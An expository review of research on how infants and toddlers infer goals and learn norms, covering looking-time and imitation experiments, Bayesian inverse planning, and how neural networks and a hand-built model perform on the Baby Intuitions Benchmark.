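# Children's Inference of Intentions and the Learning of Common-Sense Norms by People and Machines

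## Goals, intentions, norms and how they are studied

Children learn most of the customs of the people around them by watching and joining in. By the age of two or three, they follow rules that nobody has spelled out, and they object when someone else breaks one. To do this they need goal inference, which means working out from a person's actions what that person is trying to bring about. They also need to treat some of what they see as the way things ought to be done. Developmental psychologists have studied both abilities for decades. Computer scientists now study them too, because AI systems increasingly have to guess what people want and behave acceptably around them.

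Suppose a visitor sees their host tap the doorframe before entering the house. The tap may be a means to an end, such as checking whether the paint the host applied that morning is dry. It may be a habit that the host repeats at every door without caring much about it. It may be an accident. Or it may be a rule of the house that everyone who enters taps the frame.

The hand moves the same way in each case, so watching it more closely won't tell the visitor which explanation is right. The explanations differ in what the visitor should expect next. A host who was testing paint will stop once it has dried. A host with a habit will tap again tomorrow but won't mind if a guest walks straight in. If the tap was an accident, there is no reason to expect another. If there is a rule, the rest of the household will tap too, and a guest who doesn't may get a reminder or an awkward silence.

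### Goals and intentions

Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) point out in *Understanding and sharing intentions* that a single hand movement can be giving an object, lending it, returning it or getting rid of it. To explain how these actions differ, they use a model from cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. A thermostat has a set temperature, a heater that warms the room, and a sensor that registers whether the room has reached that temperature. Human action, in their account, has the same circular structure. A person has a goal, acts, compares the result with the goal, and acts again if the two don't match.

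A goal is a person's mental representation of a state of affairs they want. An intention is the plan of action the person has chosen and committed to in pursuit of that goal, so it includes the means as well as the end. For example, a person whose goal is to have a box open may intend to fetch the key from the drawer and open the box with it. There are many possible plans for a given goal, and the same movement can serve different goals. Someone cutting up a box may be trying to open it or to make kindling.

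The model also distinguishes a failed attempt, in which the action does not produce the change the person wanted, from an accident, in which the action produces something the person did not intend. An observer can often use the person's reaction as well as the outcome to tell them apart, because disappointment tends to follow a failed attempt and surprise tends to follow an accident.

A goal can be a means to a further goal. The host wants to know whether the paint is dry in order to hang a wreath on the frame, and wants the wreath up before guests arrive. Sometimes the action is itself the goal, as when a dancer wants only to make certain movements. Tomasello and colleagues describe a child walking up to a closed box with a new pair of scissors. She may just want the box open, or she may want to open it herself by cutting. If somebody opens it before she gets there, she will be pleased in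 the first case and upset in the second.

A visitor can apply the same test at the door by telling the host that the paint is dry. If the host stops tapping, the tap was a means. If the host taps anyway, the tap is probably part of what the host is trying to do, and a visitor who wants to do as the host does must copy it as well as get through the door. An imitator often has to choose in this way between doing a thing effectively and doing it the demonstrator's way.

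But correctly identifying the host's goal doesn't establish whether the host thinks others should tap too. A person can tap for the sake of tapping without believing that anyone else should.

### What people do and what they ought to do

A norm is a shared standard of what people ought or ought not to do in a given context, as opposed to what they usually do. Most norms are informal, like the one about how close to stand to a stranger. According to *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a newcomer to a group has to recognise that a norm governs a behaviour, then infer what the norm is, whom it covers, when it applies and what follows from breaking it. A norm's scope is the set of people, acts and situations it covers. A sanction is a response that penalises a breach or marks it as wrong, such as a blow, a rebuke, gossip or a cold look.

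The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave an influential account of what turns a regular pattern of behaviour into a rule. *In Defense of Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules* (Kaplan, 2021) sets out his account as two conditions: enough members of a group regularly behave in a certain way, and enough of them take an evaluative attitude to the pattern, using it as a standard for judging each instance. For example, most people walk across the street rather than skip, and most cross at crosswalks. An onlooker would merely find a skipper unusual, but may think that someone who crosses away from a crosswalk has done something impermissible, because people treat only the crosswalk pattern as a standard.

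Hart's answer faces a well-known counterexample. In baseball, fielders move closer when a weak batter comes up, and players and fans criticise those who don't. Hart's two conditions hold, yet most philosophers who have discussed the case deny that any rule requires fielders to move. A few reply that an unwritten rule does, and Kaplan also thinks the counterexample fails. Either way, the case matters for experiments with children, because people can criticise someone for acting foolishly as well as for breaking a rule.

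Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023), in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, build their review of the developmental research on a related distinction between descriptive and normative expectations. A descriptive expectation is about what someone will do, and it is wrong if the person does something else. A normative expectation is about what someone ought to do. Someone who holds one believes that a standard is in force and also demands that people meet it. Suppose the host's daughter walks in without tapping. A visitor who merely expected everyone in the house to tap should revise that expectation. A visitor who took tapping to be a rule can keep the expectation and conclude that the daughter broke the rule.

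The two kinds of expectation usually agree in ordinary life because people mostly follow the norms of their group. This makes the two hard to distinguish in experiments, especially with infants and animals, who cannot say which kind they hold.

Schmidt and Rakoczy pick out four features of norms:

- Norms set standards of correctness. If the house has a tapping rule, there is a right way to enter, and anyone can compare a particular entrance with it. A liking for tapping provides no such standard, a contrast the same psychologists draw in a later encyclopedia article, *Normativity* (2024).
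- Norms have normative force. People treat them as reasons to act, and this differs from physical compulsion. Nobody can disobey gravity, but anybody can walk in without tapping, and without that possibility there would be nothing for a rule to do.
- Norms are general. They apply to any relevant person in equivalent circumstances, including the person who enforces them.
- Norms are relative to context. Hitting is acceptable in a boxing ring and not in an office; the tap is due at this house and perhaps at no other.

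Generality and context-relativity are compatible, because a rule can bind everyone who comes through this door and have no hold next door.

Conventions are norms whose content could easily have been different. *Convention* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes them from mere regularities, such as the fact that everyone eats, sleeps and breathes. Driving on the right in the United States is a convention, since driving on the left would have worked as well. Conventions don't have to begin with an agreement. In David Hume's example, two men in a rowing boat fall into the same stroke without discussing it, because neither gets anywhere otherwise. A tapping rule has no such obvious benefit, but it is also a convention, since the household could have settled on a bow or a knock. A visitor is therefore unlikely to deduce it from general knowledge and has to learn it from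 the people in the house.

### How researchers measure norm understanding

The simplest method is to watch what children do when a norm applies, as the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget did with games of marbles in the 1930s. But behavior alone is ambiguous. Schmidt and Rakoczy give the example of a toddler who pushes a pawn one square forward, which follows the rules of chess even though the toddler may not know that there are any. Similarly, a guest who taps the doorframe may believe that tapping frees the latch. Even someone who knows a rule may follow it only to avoid trouble, so compliance by itself does not show commitment to the norm, as Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt (2014) observe in *The emergence of human prosociality*.

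Researchers can also interview children, another method Piaget pioneered. They describe a transgression and ask whether it was all right, and why. Preschoolers make surprisingly fine distinctions about how serious a breach is and how widely a rule applies. But infants cannot take part, and the questions mostly test children's knowledge of common norms, so a child can correctly say that one is supposed to tap without feeling that this gives anyone a reason to do it.

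Third-party protest comes closer to that sense of obligation and has become the main measure of norm understanding in young children. The child learns a way of doing something, then watches someone else, often a hand puppet, do it differently in a way that does the child no harm. If the child corrects the puppet or says that this is wrong, as three-year-olds readily do, the natural explanation is that the child applies a standard to others as well as to themselves. Silence proves little, because the child may be shy, may not care, or may not have understood that there was a rule.

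Protest is also ambiguous in the same way as the baseball example. Children correct a puppet that tries to draw without using a working pen, but they may be objecting only because the method won't work. Experimenters studying conventions therefore have the puppet reach its goal in some other way, so that the child cannot be objecting to inefficiency. Without this control, a study would be much harder to interpret.

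With infants, researchers rely on indirect signs such as looking time, pupil size or which of two characters a baby reaches for. The best-known looking method is violation of expectation, in which infants see one event that fits an expectation they may hold and another that breaks it. If infants look longer at the second event, and control conditions rule out other explanations, researchers conclude that the infants held the expectation.

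*The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) describes an experiment in which infants of four and a half months looked longer when a hand released a box in midair and the box stayed put than when the hand released it on a platform. The difference disappeared when the hand kept hold of the box in both positions, which suggests that the infants were responding to the missing support rather than to the sight of a box in midair.

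Critics have long suspected that such results are either noise from small samples or a response to visual novelty. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies of how infants understand objects and agents, with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. On average, the infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at the unexpected event than at the expected one, a modest effect (0.29 standard deviations) about the size of the effect of visual novelty. But the effect of visual novelty depended on whether the study had first repeated an event until the infants' interest dropped (habituation), while the effect of unexpectedness did not depend on this and weakened with age.

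That is evidence against reducing one effect to the other. The size of the effect is less certain, because one of two statistical checks suggested that journals had published favorable results more readily than others. Paulus (2022) objects more fundamentally that the method rests on too many questionable assumptions, and argues that infant psychology should abandon it. The pooled data are fairly good evidence that the results are not pure noise, but they cannot by themselves show that longer looking means what researchers who use the method take it to mean.

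Even if the method's defenders are entirely right, looking measures would still leave open whether infants understand norms. Infants who stare when the daughter walks in without a tap may think she has done wrong, or may just not have expected it. Schmidt and Rakoczy hold that looking measures alone cannot in principle distinguish these possibilities, and they treat the infant findings as evidence about precursors of norm understanding.

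### Language models and agents

Language models are the AI systems that researchers now most often compare with children. A language model is a program that calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. Its developers begin with a network of adjustable numbers, often many billions, and a vast collection of text from books, websites and other sources. The program predicts each word in the collection from those before it, and after each batch of predictions an automatic procedure changes the numbers slightly to make the actual next word more probable.

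After this stage, a model can continue almost any text, but it is an unreliable assistant. It may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers therefore adjust it in a further stage, post-training, by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding the outputs that human or automatic graders prefer. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international scientific assessment of that name, reports that improvements in AI increasingly come from post-training. It adds that performance remains uneven, and that models that excel in complex settings fail at tasks as simple as counting objects.

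A model acts as an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a web browser or a computer's file system, and let it work in a loop. It is given a task, produces text that other software carries out as an action, receives the result as new input, and continues until the task is finished or something stops it. This is roughly the same loop as the thermostat's, with a person's instruction supplying the goal. An agent asked to tidy a shared folder has to infer from a vague request what that person wants and follow any unwritten rules the office has about other people's files.

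Descriptive and normative expectations are hard to tell apart in a language model. Predicting text is a descriptive task, but the text is full of sentences about what people should do, so a model can learn to produce such sentences fluently. When it writes that guests ought to tap the doorframe, it may be applying a standard, or it may only be continuing the text as people usually would. Its words alone do not show which it is doing, just as a guest's tap does not show whether the guest is following a rule.

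Children can infer a goal from a single observed action, and then a rule from that goal. One question about current models is which of the mechanisms behind these inferences they share. Another is what we can learn about a machine from tests made for children. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

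## How infants and toddlers infer what someone is trying to do

Where infants look and what they copy suggest that they connect a reach with its target by about five months. Towards the end of the first year, they seem to notice when someone takes a needless detour. In the second year, they complete actions that an adult tried and failed to complete, and they may respond differently depending on whether someone chose an action or was forced into it by circumstances. These later abilities matter most for learning norms but are also the most disputed.

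### Reaches, detours and effort

In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward published an experiment whose design many laboratories have used since. Nine-month-olds watched an actor repeatedly grasp one of two toys placed side by side until they lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions, and the actor reached either along a new path to the old toy or along the old path to the new toy. The infants looked longer when the hand followed the old path to the new toy, as if they had expected it to reach for the same toy as before. Infants who remembered the reach as a movement through space should have found the new path more surprising. Infants who saw an inanimate object, rather than a hand, touch the toy did not show this pattern.

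Three-month-olds, who cannot yet reach for and pick up objects, look equally long at both events. One explanation is that infants must perform an action themselves before they can understand its goal. Some evidence from older infants fits this explanation. In the experiments of *Infant action understanding* (2024), infants who had practised using a cane as a tool later copied the goal of an experimenter's tool use, and among infants without that practice, the more skilled ones were better at recognising the goal. But Woo and colleagues (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, argue that such experience isn't necessary. On their account, three-month-olds are undecided about whether a reach aims at an object or a place, and they can learn which it is by watching a particular person reach several times. If so, practice improves an ability that infants already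 have.

An observer who knows someone's goal can also judge which movements make sense. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, tested this with an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. Once the infants had lost interest, the barrier disappeared, and the small circle either jumped as before or went straight across. The twelve-month-olds looked longer at the jump, even though it was more familiar. A comparison group of infants, who had seen the circle jump with nothing in its way from the start, did not look longer at the jump. The researchers concluded that one-year-olds evaluate whether an action is a reasonable way to reach a goal.

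*Beyond rational imitation* (Király, Csibra and Gergely, 2013) bases this conclusion on the principle that actions bring about goal states and that agents use the most efficient action available in the situation. An observer who knows any two of the goal, the action and the constraints can therefore infer the third. For example, someone who sees a detour and knows the goal can guess that there is a hidden obstacle, while someone who sees both the detour and the obstacle can work out where the agent is heading.

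None of this requires an infant to think about minds. We can explain why a chicken crossed the road by saying that crossing gets it to the other side, or that it wanted to be there, and only the second explanation mentions a mental state. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), from the same research group, proposed that infants first explain actions by their outcomes and later build on this to explain them by wants and beliefs. Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, suggest a reading of the looking studies that assumes even less of infants. Things that move towards a goal don't usually take roundabout routes, so an infant could stare at the pointless jump only because it is abnormal.

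A 2017 study by Shari Liu and colleagues is harder to explain in this way. Ten-month-olds watched an animated character that was willing to clear a bigger obstacle to reach one target than to reach another. When the character could then reach both targets freely, the infants expected it to prefer the one for which it had made the greater effort. The result was the same when the researchers varied the width of a gap or the steepness of a slope instead of the height of a wall. The infants had not seen the character choose between the two targets before, so they could not have relied on a memory of its usual choice. Liu and colleagues modelled the infants' expectations as inverse planning, which means working backwards from an action to the goals and values that would make it a sensible plan. The general doubts about looking times apply here too, but the infants seem to have inferred how much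 the character valued each target, which no single event showed them.

### Failed attempts and accidents

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, measured toddlers' copying instead of their looking. He presented forty 18-month-olds with five purpose-built objects, including a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard and a string of beads with a cylinder to put it in. Ten toddlers saw the experimenter complete the intended action with each object. Another ten saw him try three times and fail. For example, his hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, or he let go of the beads too early and they landed on the table. He showed no disappointment and made no comment. The remaining toddlers were in two control groups, one of which saw him handle the objects in other ways.

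The toddlers who had seen only failures produced the intended act with 80% of the objects, about as often as those who had seen the act succeed (76%) and far more often than the control groups. In a second experiment, a mechanical device with pincers went through the same motions with the dumbbell, including the slip. Toddlers were less likely to pull the dumbbell apart if they had watched the device than if they had watched a person. Meltzoff concluded from both results that 18-month-olds see people, but not machines, as having goals behind their movements.

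The finding has held up in other 18-month-olds, but 12-month-olds seldom complete a failed act. Schwier and colleagues point out that the younger infants may still understand the goal, because the task also requires them to imagine a result they have never seen and then bring it about.

Toddlers might work out the intended act from the objects rather than from what the adult does. Beads dangling at the rim of a cylinder, for example, suggest putting them in. To test this, Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, repeated Meltzoff's procedure with forty 19-month-olds and replaced one of his control conditions. In the new condition, toddlers saw the beads next to the cylinder and then inside it, but a cardboard screen hid the experimenter's actions. Within twenty seconds they produced the intended act with 48% of the objects, compared with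 54% for toddlers who had watched failed attempts, 76% for those who had watched successes and 25% for those who had watched unrelated handling.

The same researchers then removed the result as well. In an experiment with forty 17-month-olds, one group saw the experimenter hold the beads still about a centimetre above the cylinder for ten seconds, then put them back. These toddlers produced the intended act with 48% of the objects, compared with 44% for toddlers who had seen failed attempts. In both experiments, toddlers who had watched a success began with the intended act about 60% of the time. Those who had watched failures did so only 32% and 24% of the time. Huang and colleagues question whether these toddlers understood what the experimenter wanted, since they more often began with something else.

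This is a good challenge, but it is weaker than it first looks. Each group had only ten toddlers, too few to treat two similar averages as evidence that the conditions were equivalent. Watching failed attempts also helped toddlers much less in London than in Meltzoff's laboratory, for reasons Huang and colleagues could not fully explain. The screen condition shows that toddlers can reach the intended act by another route, but not that they take that route when they watch someone fail, since a failure never reveals the finished result. The beads held over the cylinder are more of a problem for Meltzoff, although an adult holding them there may well look to a toddler like somebody about to drop them in. If the objects alone explained everything, toddlers should have done about as well after watching the pincers as after watching the hands. However, Meltzoff tried the device only with the dumbbell,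 and a machine is strange enough to affect toddlers in other ways. On balance, toddlers clearly go beyond the movements in front of them, but we can't tell from the re-enactment task alone how much of this comes from understanding the person and how much from understanding the object.

Accidents offer a cleaner comparison, because an action can produce the same interesting result whether or not anyone intended it. In *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions* (Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello, 1998), an adult performed two-step actions that produced such results. She marked some as intentional by saying "There!" and others as accidental by saying "Woops!". When the twenty infants then had a chance to produce the result themselves, they copied almost twice as many intentional actions as accidental ones.

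The actions an object lends itself to can't easily explain this difference, but the words might. A child who has often heard "woops" after a spill may have learned not to copy actions followed by that word, without any idea of what the adult intended. Even this simpler ability would help someone learn a custom, because it would keep them from copying some mistakes.

### Rational imitation

In a 1988 study, Meltzoff showed 14-month-olds an adult who leaned forward and switched on a light box with his forehead. A week later, eight of twelve infants tried it with their own heads, even though they could have used their hands. None of the infants in the control groups tried it with their heads.

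In a 2002 experiment, György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király tested whether it mattered that the adult could have used her hands instead. The adult pretended to be cold and put a blanket around her shoulders. For some infants she left it hanging and laid her hands on the table, and for others she held it closed with both hands. She then lit the lamp with her forehead. Later, 69% of the infants who had seen her with her hands free used their heads to light the lamp, compared with 21% of those who had seen her holding the blanket.

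The researchers' explanation became known as rational imitation, which means copying an unusual action only when the person doing it seems to have chosen it freely. If the woman is holding a blanket, the infant can infer that she used her head because her hands were occupied. The infant's own hands are free, so the infant has no reason to use anything else. But if the woman's hands were also free, she must have had some reason for using her head, and the infant copies the action to find out what it was.

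Schwier and colleagues found a similar pattern in 32 twelve-month-olds with a different task. An adult made a toy dog enter a house by jumping down the chimney, with the front door either open or locked. The door was then open for every infant's turn. Of the 16 infants who had seen the door open during the demonstration, 13 sent the dog down the chimney at least once, compared with 7 of the 16 who had seen it locked. The difference appeared only on the second of two trials. It may also be confounded, since a door that has just opened may be more attractive to an infant who has only seen it shut.

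Most of the debate has been about the lamp task. *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* (Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues, 2012) changed what was distracting about the scene. Király and colleagues varied whether the model addressed the infant. In *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017), the model put on the blanket without any sign that she was cold. The table shows how many infants touched the lamp with their heads in each case.

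| Experiment | Distinctive feature | Model's hands free | Model's hands busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study (2002) | Model pretended to be cold | 69% | 21% |
| Beisert and colleagues | Close repeat of the original | 10 of 14 (71%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Beisert and colleagues | Infants got used to the wrapped blanket first | not tested | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Beisert and colleagues | Two red smileys on the table | 8 of 15 (53%) | not tested |
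| Király and colleagues | Close repeat of the original | 11 of 17 (65%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Király and colleagues | Model ignored the infant | 5 of 17 (29%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Heimann and colleagues | No sign that the model was cold | 12 of 26 (46%) | 17 of 37 (46%) |

Beisert and colleagues suspected that the sight of a woman wrapped in a blanket up to her chin might distract infants from what she did with her head. To let one group get used to the blanket, they had the model wear it during a five-minute warm-up in which she played ball with the infant by kicking. Her hands were at least as obviously unavailable as before, so on the rational account copying should have stayed low. Instead, it rose to the level of the group that had seen her hands free.

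The reverse manipulation, in which smileys were meant to distract infants from a model whose hands were free, worked less well, and the drop in copying was small enough to be due to chance. The Max Planck Society's press release about the study, *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* (2012), nevertheless says copying dropped "considerably". In it, Moritz Daum, who led the research group, concludes that rational thinking can be ruled out at this age. That conclusion is too strong because the case for distraction rests mainly on one group of fifteen infants, although the original explanation has difficulty accounting for their behavior.

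Another rival explanation is that infants copy the head touch when the model's posture matches one they can adopt. Markus Paulus and colleagues noticed that infants prop themselves up with their hands on the table when they lean forward to touch the lamp with their heads. A model with free hands does the same, and seeing her may activate the same movement in the infants. Heimann and colleagues report that Paulus's group found plenty of copying when the model's hands rested on two balls on the table, and less when her hands were in the air. But the infants who had got used to the blanket copied a model whose posture didn't match their own, so this explanation doesn't cover all the results either.

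Király and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original experiment, also came to reject its explanation. They objected that it treated copying as rational when the model's hands were free and not copying as rational when the hands were busy, so no result could count against it. This is a little harsh, because the 2002 study did predict a difference between the groups and could have failed to find one. But they are right that it did not explain why the infants copied the head action at all. The infants knew the easy way to light the lamp. In the 2013 experiments, every infant used a hand first, and hands always worked, whereas about a third of those who tried with their heads never managed to light the lamp that way.

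Their new explanation relies heavily on ostensive cues, signals such as eye contact or calling a name that mark an action as a demonstration for the learner. An infant who notices these signals expects to learn something about the lamp. If the model's hands are busy, the infant learns that touching the lamp turns it on, and the busy hands explain why she used her head. If her hands are free, her head is a poor way to touch the lamp, so the infant concludes that using the head is part of the lesson and is how one ought to operate such a lamp.

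To test this, the researchers had the demonstrator enter the room without looking at or speaking to the infant, who was playing on the floor about two metres away. She attracted the infant's attention with a buzzer and then gave the same demonstration the other infants had seen. The difference between the free-hands and busy-hands groups disappeared. If the blanket had distracted the infants in the earlier groups, it should have done so here as well. Király and colleagues add that infants in all the groups watched the demonstration for about the same length of time. This is weaker evidence against distraction than they suggest, because an infant staring at the blanket is also looking at the demonstrator.

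They have better evidence against the idea that infants copy the movement itself. Of the 28 infants who used their heads, only three began with the forehead. Ten used their mouths, others used a nose or a cheek, and eight only brought their heads close. The infants seem to have remembered that their heads should touch the lamp and worked out the details themselves. In a further experiment, the model, with her hands free, stopped two centimetres short of the lamp, and it stayed dark. Only one of 14 infants copied her. Eye contact and a friendly voice are therefore not enough to get infants to copy an action, which also has to achieve something.

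One result is as hard to reconcile with the new explanation as with the old one. The infants who had got used to the blanket also saw a model whose hands were busy, which explained why she used her head. She addressed them throughout, and they should have learned only that touching the lamp lights it. Yet most of them used their heads. A defender could say that five minutes of kicking a ball had turned doing things without hands into a game, but that would need to be tested separately.

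Across two studies of 63 children, one in a laboratory and the other at home or in day care, Heimann and colleagues found that copying was equally common whether the model's hands were visible or covered. The rational account did not predict this. Neither did the distraction account, because the covered model was wrapped in the same sort of eye-catching blanket. Heimann and colleagues suggest that the missing shiver may have mattered, since without it an infant has less reason to think that the woman needs her hands to hold the blanket. An earlier study of younger infants fits this suggestion, as twelve-month-olds copied selectively only when the experimenters had tied the model's hands to the table. But if the effect depends on how obvious the constraint is, it is less robust than its fame suggests.

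Later work with the lamp has not made the finding look more reliable. Altınok, Király and Gergely recount in *The Propensity to Learn Shared Cultural Knowledge from Social Group Members* that 14-month-olds copied the head touch selectively from people who spoke the infants' own language, but that a follow-up with slightly older infants reproduced this only when the demonstrations were on video. Nobody appears to have pooled the head-touch experiments in a meta-analysis, and most of them have fewer than twenty infants per group.

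The difference between free and busy hands is probably real, since three close versions of the experiment found effects of nearly the same size, but its cause is still unclear. A one-year-old may weigh the demonstrator's options, attend to what she seems to be teaching, or just see her head movement more clearly when no blanket is in the way. The chimney task is some evidence for the first explanation because it needs no blanket. None of the experiments tested whether the infants thought that other people should use their heads too.

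Telling chosen actions from forced or accidental ones helps someone learn the customs of a house, even before they have a rule in mind. Suppose the host comes home with both arms full of shopping, pushes the door open with a hip, then stumbles and knocks a shoulder against the frame. A visitor who noticed only the movements would have to consider the push and the knock as possible parts of the proper way to enter. A visitor who can read intentions will attribute the push to the shopping and the knock to the stumble, and so start looking for a rule among the things people chose to do.

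## Goal inference as a computation, and machines on infants' tests

Computer scientists have built mathematical models of the reasoning that psychologists attribute to infants, and they have turned infant experiments into tests for machines. In 2021, neural networks failed most of these tests even after thousands of practice episodes. A hand-built model passed nearly all of them the following year. Some general-purpose AI models now do about as well as adults on the simplest task, without special training.

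### Inverse planning

A planner starts from a goal and looks for actions that reach it with little effort. Inverse planning, which Liu and colleagues used to model infants' expectations about effort, starts from the actions and infers the goal. The observer needs a prior, which is a probability for each possible goal before the agent has moved, and a model of how an agent with a given goal would act. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from evidence, then combines the two.

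In the usual agent model, agents prefer cheap plans but sometimes choose badly. Let Q(a, g) be the utility of taking action a and then continuing to goal g by the best route. If each step costs one unit and nothing else matters, Q is minus the total number of steps. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its utility:

P(a | g) = exp(β × Q(a, g)) ÷ [sum of exp(β × Q(a′, g)) over every available action a′]

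The number β stands for the agent's efficiency. At zero the agent moves at random, and as β grows it takes the best option almost every time. For each goal, the observer multiplies the prior by the probability of every action seen so far:

P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × P(first action | g) × P(second action | g) × …

Suppose a shape is moving along a corridor. A ball lies in an alcove one step off the corridor, and a box lies at the far end. The observer thinks the shape is equally likely to want either object and sets β to 1. Until the shape reaches the alcove, each step is equally likely whether it wants the ball or the box, so the odds stay even.

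At the mouth of the alcove, the shape can turn in, go on or go back. If its goal is the ball, reaching it takes one step by turning in and three by going on or back, because the shape would have to return. The formula then gives a probability of 0.11 for going on. If its goal is the box, going on is the best choice and either alternative adds two steps, so the probability of going on is 0.79.

If the shape keeps going, multiplying each number by the prior of 0.5 and rescaling the results to add up to one gives an 88% probability that it wants the box. After another step in the same direction, the probability is 98%. With a β of 0.2, the same two steps would raise it only to 69%, because a careless agent might well overshoot the ball. An observer therefore has to judge both how efficient an agent is and what it wants, often from the same movements.

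The calculation also applies to the host who taps the doorframe. Tapping takes effort and does nothing to get the host indoors, so it is improbable if entering is the only goal. A goal that includes the tap explains it better. But the calculation can only compare the hypotheses it is given, and none of these is about what other people ought to do.

Inverse planning also predicts adults' judgments well. In an experiment in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), people saw someone make a move with blocks and judged which of two final arrangements the person was aiming for. In other trials, they saw the initial and final arrangements and judged which move had come first. The paper's model, GenEA, gave answers that correlated with people's at 0.88, more strongly than those of any rival model tested.

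### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) rebuilds several infant experiments as short, silent animations. The viewer looks down on simple shapes moving around a grid with walls. Each episode begins with eight familiarization trials in which an agent behaves consistently, for example by always going to the same one of two objects. A test trial follows, with either an expected or an unexpected ending.

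As in the infant studies, the unexpected ending usually looks more like what came before than the expected ending does, which penalises a system that relies on appearances. The researchers measure a network's "surprise" by its largest prediction error during the ending. The network gets a point if this error is larger for the unexpected ending, so guessing would score 50%.

Two of the tasks adapt Woodward's reaching experiment and the detour experiment of Gergely and colleagues. A third tests whether a system ties a preference to a particular agent instead of assuming that a new agent shares it. In a fourth, walls surround the agent's favourite object, and the agent may reasonably settle for the other one. In the last, a key removes a barrier, and an agent should fetch the key only when the barrier is in its way.

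The benchmark comes with 28,000 training episodes, all with expected endings. The elements of the tests appear separately in these episodes. In one set, an agent travels across the grid to the only object there. In another, an agent chooses consistently between two objects right beside it. A system that has understood both should predict that an agent will cross the grid to reach its favourite of two objects, but no training episode shows this.

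Gandhi and colleagues trained three neural networks, two to predict the agent's next move and one to predict the next video frame. All three learned the training tasks, but none passed the test of preferences. Two scored about 48%, and in roughly 70% of trials they predicted that the agent would go to the closer object, regardless of what it had chosen before. The third scored 26% because it had linked the preference to a place instead of an object, a mistake that Woodward's infants avoided.

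The networks scored above 90% at predicting efficient paths. However, the two that ignored preferences predicted efficient paths even for agents that had made pointless detours throughout familiarization. They had apparently learned that agents take short routes to objects, which is true in every training episode, but the tests require more. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that distance may have added to the difficulty, since in training, agents chose between objects only in very short trials.

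Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, then showed the animations to 11-month-olds over Zoom. In the larger of two experiments, with 58 infants, they found the predicted looking pattern in only two of six tasks. The infants looked longer when an agent abandoned its usual object for the other one, and when an efficient agent took a needless detour. The researchers had found the same in the smaller experiment, which included only these two tasks.

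The other four failures may be due to the displays. For example, a new agent appeared only in the expected ending of one task and may have attracted attention for that reason. The key was also a tool that the infants had never handled.

Stojnić and colleagues report that the networks resembled the infants less than an imaginary observer who found both endings of every task equally surprising did. This is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems, because the infants responded similarly to both endings on most tasks, so a system that answered everything correctly would probably have resembled them poorly too. The researchers also conclude that infants expect a previously inefficient agent to become efficient in a new environment. But the infants did not look reliably longer when such an agent stayed inefficient. The researchers base their conclusion on finding no clear difference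 between this result and the one for efficient agents.

### A model that passed, and what its designers built in

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) applied inverse planning to the benchmark. The model also keeps a running estimate of each agent's preferences and efficiency. It starts by assuming that an agent is equally likely to choose either of two objects. If the agent then picks the same one eight times, the model assigns a probability of 9 in 10 to the agent picking it again on the next trial. The model rates an ending as implausible if the ending sharply changes its estimate of the agent's goal or efficiency, or if none of its hypotheses explains the movement well.

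| What the observer should predict | Three neural networks | Model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | 11-month-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent returns to its preferred object, not to the old place | 26–48% | 99.7% | Looked longer at the unexpected ending |
| A new agent need not share the preference | 48–50% | 99.2% | No reliable difference |
| The agent may take the other object if its favourite is out of reach | 74–82% | 99.7% | No reliable difference |
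| An efficient agent gives up its detour when the obstacle has gone | 93–99% | 94.9% | Looked longer at the unexpected ending |
| An agent that made pointless detours may go on doing so | 50–74% | 96.6% | No reliable difference |
| The agent ignores the key when the barrier is not in its way | 55–78% | 97.0% | No reliable difference |

Much of this success came from what the designers supplied. Their model read the position and identity of every object from the benchmark's data files, so it did not have to interpret the videos. The designers also programmed the rules of the grid, including what keys and locks do. They built in the assumptions that agents have preferences, that one agent's preferences are no evidence of another's, and that agents tend to act efficiently.

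One step even removes unreachable objects from the list of possible goals, which is essentially the answer to the task with the walled-in object. The researchers set the thresholds for implausibility using 220 episodes of their own and adjusted some values by hand. Unlike the official training set, these episodes included implausible endings.

The model learned for itself which object a particular agent liked and how directly that agent moved, using eight trials, as an infant might. The built-in assumptions are enough for these tasks, but the result doesn't show how an infant or a machine could acquire them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of engineering gets harder as environments become more realistic.

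Later neural networks narrowed the gap with infants but did not close it. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* (2022), Hein and Diepold used a video transformer, which is related to the networks behind current language models. It matched the infants more closely than earlier networks did, scoring 82% on preferences but only 30% on agents that had moved inefficiently.

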